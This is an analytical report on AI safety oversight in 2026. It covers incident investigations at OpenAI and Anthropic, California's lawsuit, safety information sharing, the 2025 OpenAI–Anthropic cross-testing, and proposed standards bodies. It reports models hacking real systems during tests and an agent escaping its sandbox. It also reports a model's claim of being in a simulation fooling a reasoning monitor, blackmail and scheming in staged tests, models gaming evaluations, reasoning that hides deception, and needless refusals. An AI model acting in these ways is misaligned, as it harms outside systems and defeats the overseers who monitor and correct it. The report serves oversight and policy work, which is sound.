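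A government tester that causes an incident needs an outside investigator as much as a company does. AISI had an incident in its own test, which it had deliberately connected to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared it with those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

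### METR's unfinished investigation at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic initially said the models seemed to have believed the targets were part of a simulation.

In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, AISI was more cautious in its August report, saying it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. A first report on an incident should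 describe what the model did without drawing conclusions about its motives.

Anthropic's September analysis covered the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a test Anthropic then built to recreate parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, which shows that the behaviour could recur.

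Anthropic also tested its fixes on the original transcripts. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model insisted it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that failure, though it was still investigating itself.

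METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. Its researchers can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms are much better than those of a planned two-day visit.

The investigation led Anthropic to a fourth incident before it produced any findings. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch that its original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed, and the incident was in that batch. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

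METR had not listed a report on these incidents among its publications by 23 November 2026. Its November report on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is a separate project, as The Indian Express points out. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they ended in early November, so METR probably extended the work or is still writing it up.

### What California's lawsuit adds

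The investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on the companies' consent, but California can use subpoenas. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

In a suit filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the company had made only 27 such incidents public. The total is also higher than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Losing control of an agent in a test doesn't necessarily mean the agent attacked anyone, and no court has examined the claim. But if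 the number is right, METR and Redwood studied one incident out of more than 80, under terms that kept them from asking whether it was part of a pattern.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's repairs fell short. When a model in training escaped its sandbox on 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected the problem within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. That would seem to break the company's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert, if the limit already applied to that run.

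Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson also cited the independent report as evidence of the company's openness. That report can't be used to rebut the state's main allegation, that OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring were inadequate, because its agreed scope excluded assessing the safeguards.

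California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that METR could only request. But it is a poor way to find out why a model misbehaved, because the court has to decide who is liable, and a company in litigation has good reason to tell voluntary investigators less. METR's November agreement with OpenAI is too narrow to make up for this, so for now California may be the only outsider trying to get the full list.

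## Sharing safety information and testing each other's models

Rival developers could warn each other about mistakes like the faulty test set-ups that let Anthropic's and Meta's models access the internet, without revealing much about their products. Other safety information is harder to share, because the details that help a rival fix a weakness may also help it compete.

### What is worth sharing and what it gives away

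| Information | How a rival could use it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as the accounts or network addresses an attacker uses | Block the same attacker | Who the customers are and how the developer spots attackers |
| Weaknesses, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Check its own models for the same flaw | Which products are open to attack |
| Dangerous abilities in a new model | Start testing for them earlier | How capable an unreleased model is |
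| Test methods | Find failures its own tests miss | Which dangers the developer has overlooked |
| Incident reports | Correct the same mistake | Training methods, internal tools and grounds for a lawsuit |
| Results from testing a rival's model | Get a second opinion on its own model | The model's weak points, and answers the tester could use for training |

Developers should probably start by sharing model weaknesses and test methods. A trick that works on one model often works on others, and a developer that hears about it can try it on its own model the same day. But a shared test loses its value if developers train their models to pass it, so they should agree to keep some of the questions out of training.

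Companies can also share a conclusion without sharing the evidence behind it. In December 2026, thezvi reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies had issued a joint statement urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Companies can issue a warning like this while revealing little about their models, but engineers then have little to test.

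### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had put more than $10 million into research and evaluations on AI security (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

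In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. All six current members take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an incident within a set time, and from incident response, in which the people affected work to contain it. Members can share a weakness before anyone has exploited it.

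According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, such as some questions about biology.

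The Forum says that this has supported its members' work on safety, but it hasn't published how many reports they exchanged, how quickly they acted on them or whether any report stopped an attack. Outsiders therefore know that members use the channel, but not whether it makes anyone safer. Some secrecy is necessary because a public list of jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish yearly totals and the typical time between a warning and a fix without describing any flaws.

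The Forum's small membership is a more obvious problem. Elon Musk's AI company is not a member, and neither are any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, isn't a member either. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

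### Spotting companies that copy a model

A company can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. It has many legitimate uses, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that Chinese companies have used deceptive methods to copy their models on an industrial scale. Meserole argues that this copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the weights, anyone can use the model without a company watching for misuse.

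A single developer may struggle to recognise copying, because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several companies. Just Security lists information that developers could usefully compare, including account details, where requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a code computed from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can read the text from the hash, so two companies can find out that they received identical prompts without showing each other the prompts. The method is easy to evade, though, because changing a single letter changes the hash.

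In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying. A Just Security article published in August seems to contradict this, claiming that fear of breaking antitrust law keeps American companies from working together to stop copying.

Both can be right, because detecting copying and stopping it are separate steps. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. The companies therefore seem to have compared warning signs cautiously, while each decided alone how to respond. Bloomberg's headline made the cooperation sound broader than that. People who had drafted a proposal to relax the law wrote the Just Security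 article, so they had a reason to stress the obstacles, but Meserole's account supports them on this point.

To counter copying, companies could block the same customers or give early access only to trusted ones. If several companies have similar models, a copier needs access to only one, so a limit works only if all the companies adopt it. Agreeing on such limits is also the kind of joint decision that worries antitrust lawyers most.

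The companies may have gone further since. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He thought the three companies didn't need an antitrust exemption, but he didn't give details of the work.

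### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. They published their results on 27 August, after showing them to each other to avoid serious misunderstandings. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company tested the other's models through the API, which lets outside software use a model, rather than through the consumer app. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models that might otherwise have blocked the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves tended to behave, and an ordinary user might have received a safer answer.

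Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested whether models would help with harmful requests, flatter users, leak information to expose wrongdoing, protect themselves from being shut down or replaced, or evade oversight. In most of these tests, an AI agent based on Claude invented a situation and played the user. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversation, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

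GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, they often gave detailed help with tasks such as planning an attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own best models on most of the tests, a finding that is easier to believe because it favours a competitor.

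OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models put their developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. In the scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, a model might have to choose between admitting that a programming task was impossible and falsely claiming to have finished it.

| Test | Tester | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
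| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 about 4%, Sonnet 4 under 1% | Claude did the scoring |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 9%, o4-mini 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% | Models can often look up the answer in practice |
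| Scheming in 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI built most scenarios to catch its own smaller models |

Because of the refusals, a single figure can mislead. The Claude models made up very few facts, largely because they often declined to answer. In one test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. Which is better depends on what the user needs.

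Both companies' tools put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using it in about 6% of conversations. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, the Claude models scored worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a polite, nuanced refusal as a failure. Next time, each company should first check the other's software on a few trial conversations.

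The companies also had unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic could not run tests on OpenAI's models that required reading their private reasoning. OpenAI found that Opus 4's reasoning often avoided words related to lying even when the model was misleading someone. It found its own o3 more explicit about plans to mislead, which makes o3 easier to monitor.

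### What the companies learned

OpenAI found that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed problems it was already working on, such as flattery and help with misuse. But some of the scenarios, including those about whistleblowing, covered topics that OpenAI's own tests gave less attention. OpenAI also concluded that shared test software would make another round easier, and suggested that independent evaluators and government institutes could help provide it.

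Anthropic gained new evidence about its models and many ideas for improving its tests. But Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several of its tests. Publishing seems the right approach for finding known problems, but a rival's researchers can still help by pursuing a strange result that a published test was not designed to explore.

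The biggest limitation was that both companies tested only models already on sale, so the findings could improve later models but came too late to affect the release of the ones tested. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, a successor to one of the models in the exercise. Neither company examined the other's training, internal monitoring or unreleased models, so a similar exercise in 2026 would have missed the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

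### The second round that apparently fell through

Researchers at both companies hoped to repeat the exercise, according to Dataconomy. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a formal agreement. Lawyers from both companies took part in the talks earlier that year, according to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The deal would have been legally binding, but would again have covered only commercial models.

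Reports then conflicted on whether the talks were continuing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described them as still in progress on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. By early December, neither company had announced a signed agreement or published results, so the second round has apparently not happened.

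Ehsan suggests two likely obstacles. A tester can use the answers it collects to copy the model, and a written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway. The draft dealt with the first by forbidding each company to keep the other's data. But a tester that deletes its transcripts can't recheck a disputed result. A third party could hold the transcripts instead and release them only if the companies disagreed.

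The second obstacle seems a poor reason to refuse testing. Companies that might ignore a serious warning need one most, and avoiding the warning doesn't make their models safer. Still, one company's lawyers have little reason to accept a risk that competitors avoid.

In September, Musk proposed a more ambitious version in which his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would test one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Testing before release would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, but Musk said his rivals had not agreed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, he had earlier suggested a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Such a call would be much easier to arrange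 than testing.

Outside testers can make some comparisons without the companies' cooperation. Gray Swan, a startup, tested many developers' models on the same 25 scenarios to see how often they cheated to get a high score. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. An independent tester can therefore do much of what a rival company would do to test released models. OpenAI has already given its embedded assessors more access to unreleased models than the draft deal would have given Anthropic.

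### Using a neutral go-between

Developers can pool what they know without showing it to each other if they send it to someone they all trust. The go-between needs staff who understand the models and have no stake in any of the companies. It works in five steps:

1. The developers agree on the subject, a standard form, a deadline and a list of forbidden topics, such as prices, customers and launch dates.
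2. Each sends its report separately and never sees the others.
3. The go-between removes names and commercial details, asks questions and, if possible, tests the weakness itself.
4. Every developer receives the same finding at the same time.
5. The developers check their own models and tell the go-between whether they have fixed the problem.

Suppose three developers each partly understand the same weakness in long-running agents. When an agent's history gets too long, its software replaces the history with a summary, which sometimes leaves out a safety rule.

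| Developer | What it knows | What it doesn't know | What the go-between removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its agent broke a rule in 12 of 400 long sessions and in none of 2,000 short ones | Why | A customer's name and the exact length of the sessions |
| B | 30 of 200 summaries left out a rule | Whether this causes any harm | The point at which its software writes a summary |
| C | Repeating the rules after each summary made its agent more reliable | That this fixes a safety problem | The launch date of its next agent |

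Developer A has seen a failure but doesn't know its cause, B has found a cause but hasn't linked it to a failure, and C has a fix that it considers a minor improvement. Explaining the weakness doesn't require the length of A's sessions, from which rivals would learn how long its agent can work alone, or B's detail, which would reveal something about the design of its product.

The go-between still has to check that the three reports describe the same problem. It gives each developer's agent a harmless rule, such as never opening a certain folder, and then forces a summary. In 600 runs, 200 on each agent, the agents break the rule 27 times (4.5%). When the software repeats the rule after the summary, they break it once in another 600 runs.

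It would be a mistake to send everyone the figure of 27. If A knew that its own agent had failed five times, it could work out that its two rivals had failed 22 times between them. With so few participants, even "two of the three agents failed" would tell the developer whose agent passed that both its rivals have the problem. The go-between should give each developer its own result privately and send all three a rougher finding:

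*Agents can lose a safety rule when software summarises their history. In our tests, they then broke the rule in between 1% and 10% of runs. Repeating the rules after every summary nearly always prevented this.*

The finding should come with the test, so that each developer can repeat it after changing its software.

The go-between also keeps a log of:

- who sent each report and when
- what it removed and why
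- what it sent back, to whom and when
- any later questions and its answers
- which developers retested their agents, and the results

An auditor or a competition authority could use the log to check that the developers had exchanged only safety information. The log should leave out the removed details, and the go-between should delete the original reports on an agreed date unless the law requires it to keep them. Otherwise the go-between would build up a collection of several companies' secrets, which would be an attractive target for hackers.

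A developer may be tempted to read the pooled findings and contribute nothing. One remedy is to require every participant to submit a report, or a signed statement that it looked and found nothing, before it receives them. The procedure is also too slow for an attack in progress, when the go-between should send a short warning at once and do the analysis later.

The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, since it already has the legal agreements and secure channels. But it depends on its members for support, and a smaller developer might not trust it with a weakness that its largest competitors share. A government institute or an evaluator such as METR would be more independent of any one company. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. That body could also take on the role,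 but it would need to show that it serves more than its founders.

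## Writing common safety standards for rival companies

A developer that hears about a weakness through a go-between can still decide how to respond. A common safety standard removes some of that freedom, because every company that adopts it has to meet the same requirement. The standard has to settle five things, shown here for a coding agent.

| What to settle | Example | Why rivals might disagree |
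|---|---|---|
| The risk | The agent breaks into outside systems without permission | They seldom do, since none of them wants such an incident |
| The test | 1,000 tasks that tempt the agent to leave its sandbox | Each company prefers the test software it knows |
| The passing level | No more than two escapes | The level may block one company's next model and not another's |
| Who checks | An assessor the company did not choose | The assessor will see trade secrets |
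| What follows a failure | No release until the agent passes a new test | A delay costs sales |

Rival companies can often agree on the risk, and a shared test saves them all work. Agreeing on the passing level is harder, because each company can roughly predict its next model's score and will prefer a level that the model can meet. Companies have more to lose from failing when an outsider checks the results and the penalty is real, so a company that likes the test may still reject the standard.

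The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all cover biological weapons, but each describes the dangerous level of ability differently.

### The same test with different effort

Suppose two developers agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes 20 or more of 100 hacking tasks. They use the same tasks, but the standard doesn't specify how many attempts a model gets at each one. Developer A allows one attempt, while Developer B allows ten and counts a task as completed if any of them works.

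On every task, A's model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each attempt, and B's model has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − chance of success per attempt)^(number of attempts)

For B's model, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| | Expected score with one attempt | Expected score with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 10 | 65 |
| B's model | 5 | 40 |

The standard rewards Company A for making less effort. Company A reports a score of 10 and releases its model as it is. Company B reports 40 and has to add safeguards, although its model is only half as likely as Company A's to succeed at any one attempt.

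Readers can't correct for this by converting A's score. If A's model always completes the ten easiest tasks and always fails the other 90, ten attempts will also give a score of 10. Without more information, its score with ten attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 65.

A usable standard has to specify the number of attempts, the time and computing power for each, the tools the model gets, and whether its safeguards are on. In hacking tests, ten attempts are more realistic than one, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because test software built for one company's model can work poorly with another's, as happened when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025. It would be better to give each developer the same budget and let it adapt the software to its model.

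According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. This largely avoids the problem of effort, because the model needs no tools or repeated attempts. But companies would have to use the same text and the same units, because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Perplexity measures general ability, so it can't replace a test for a particular danger.

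### The promises of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. More companies joined later, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced the sixteenth in July 2024. The commitments set no common passing level for the tests and no penalty for breaking them.

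Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with good security could still score zero if it published nothing about it, so the low scores are better evidence of secrecy than of broken promises. But the commitments were so loose that outsiders could measure little besides disclosure.

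The Seoul commitments of May 2024 required companies to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025, and define the risks they would consider intolerable. Twenty companies eventually signed up, but ten months after the deadline METR counted only 12 frameworks. The companies that set capability thresholds each chose their own, so a model could be too dangerous to release under one framework and acceptable under another.

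The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, has more force because it helps companies comply with duties they already have under the AI Act. It specifies in more detail what a framework must contain and calls for outside assessment in some cases, but developers still choose many of their own risk levels. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission could not start enforcing the Act's duties on these companies until August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the signatories have followed the code.

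### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order is voluntary and rules out using the testing scheme to create a compulsory licence.

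In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to do such tests. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the main features:

- The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents.
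- Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.
- Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.
- The rules would apply to the most capable models from any country, including those with downloadable weights, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

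Hassabis's plan covers all five parts of a standard, although it leaves the passing level to be set later. It doesn't explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei agreed that models needed checking but wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. The companies largely agreed about the risks but differed widely on who should have the authority to stop a release.

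On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

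Reports have been inconsistent about how far the plan had progressed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the companies as creating a body in its headline but only exploring one in a photo caption. Some later reports treat "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", or SAFA, as the body's name, but The Information's sources described that name as tentative. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and apparently had not done so by early December. In August, Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work and became Google DeepMind's chair.

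Under the September plan, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also decide which models need an evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

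The biggest gap in the plan for SAFA is that the three companies have not explained what it could do to a member that failed a test, or to a developer that never joined. Brokers, by contrast, have to join FINRA to do most business with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel them. If SAFA has no similar powers, a company could leave after the first result it disliked.

### The White House Accord

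On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

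The text, reproduced in large part in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack other systems.
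2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The audit clause covers only whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company designs its monitor to check one agent session in 20 and the monitor reliably does so, the auditor could give it a clean report, even though 95% of sessions go unchecked. The clause also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

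The Accord has no legal weight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties, does not explain who will choose the auditors and does not set the standards they should apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

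*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, judged that the four commitments went little further than what leading developers had already promised. It saw more potential in a sentence saying that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, because that sentence might ease the companies' worries about antitrust law. The Accord was also a political change. Trump's officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

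The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
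| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that the company is keeping to the Accord | Whether the public will learn the result |

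OpenAI and Anthropic can meet several of these deadlines with arrangements they already have, but METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers only one training run, and a check on whether the company's controls work would have to cover more. The deadlines may lead to more change at Nvidia and SpaceX, neither of which appears in METR's assessment of four companies. In January, an outsider can easily check whether each company has named an auditor. The first thing to ask is what the auditor may examine, because that will be harder to find out.

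In November, ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in signing a separate agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The developers agreed to follow common technical standards, allow some independent testing and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known to have signed both agreements. Google and Meta are bound, at least morally, only by the Accord, and Mistral and Cohere only by the Paris call.

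### Whether large developers should write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar worry when Amodei asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law. Ferguson said developers who sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules might look as if they were "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the task force that set the Accord's deadlines.

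A standard can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to, because the cost of an audit doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough audit starts at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $10 million. Exempting start-ups, as Hassabis suggested, would help the smallest developers but not those just above the cut-off.

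What a rule requires can matter more than how much it costs to follow. If a standard requires developers to monitor how people use a model and withdraw it after an incident, a company that publishes its weights can't comply, because it can't control the copies. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but all three companies planning SAFA don't publish the weights of their leading models, so it would burden some of their competitors far more than them. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will make it hard for open-model developers to take part in setting standards.

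Supporters of industry-written rules reply that only the largest developers know enough to write them. These companies train the most capable models, see failures first and have the computing power for large tests. Hassabis argued that most of the money for a standards body would have to come from industry, because the body would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim that developers know more, because the agents' aim became clear only from OpenAI's transcripts. Without such records, outsiders might write a test for the wrong behaviour.

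This is a good argument for giving large developers a big part in designing tests. It is a much weaker argument for giving them a big part in setting the passing level, choosing the checker or deciding the penalty. Those decisions depend on how much risk the public should accept, and OpenAI has no special knowledge of that. They are also the decisions in which a company has the most to gain from a convenient rule. A sensible division would have developers supply evidence and propose tests, while a body with an independent majority sets the passing level and appoints the checkers. Hassabis's July proposal came fairly close to this. SAFA could still adopt it, since the three companies had not settled its membership rules in September.

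Some critics would leave standards to governments. Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Amodei has also moved in this direction. On 30 November he asked Congress to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A law could bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary body, but legislators would still need someone to write the tests.

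### What outside researchers can add

Outside researchers have had the most influence when they drafted something before companies had settled their own positions. METR's early work on safety frameworks is the clearest success, since it shaped both company policies and later laws. Apollo also helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI used in its 2025 exchange with Anthropic. Rival companies can correct an existing test more easily than they can agree on one from scratch, so it helps when researchers bring a working test, sample results and a list of known faults.

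Researchers can also check whether results are comparable. In the hacking example, an assessor could pick 20 of the 100 tasks at random and give A's model ten attempts at each. Based on A's reported score, the model should complete about two tasks. If it completes 13, the assessor has shown with only 200 attempts that A's test was too weak. Gray Swan avoided the problem by testing many developers' models itself. That works well for public models, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, so a standard should give the assessor the right to repeat part of any test.

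Companies often negotiate standards without those affected, including small developers, users in other countries and organisations like Hugging Face that may be harmed by someone else's model. The European Union dealt with this better than most by having independent experts lead the drafting of its code and taking comments from more than 1,000 participants. Large developers could argue their case but did not draft the text. Meta's refusal to sign shows the limits of this method, although the duties in the AI Act still apply to Meta.

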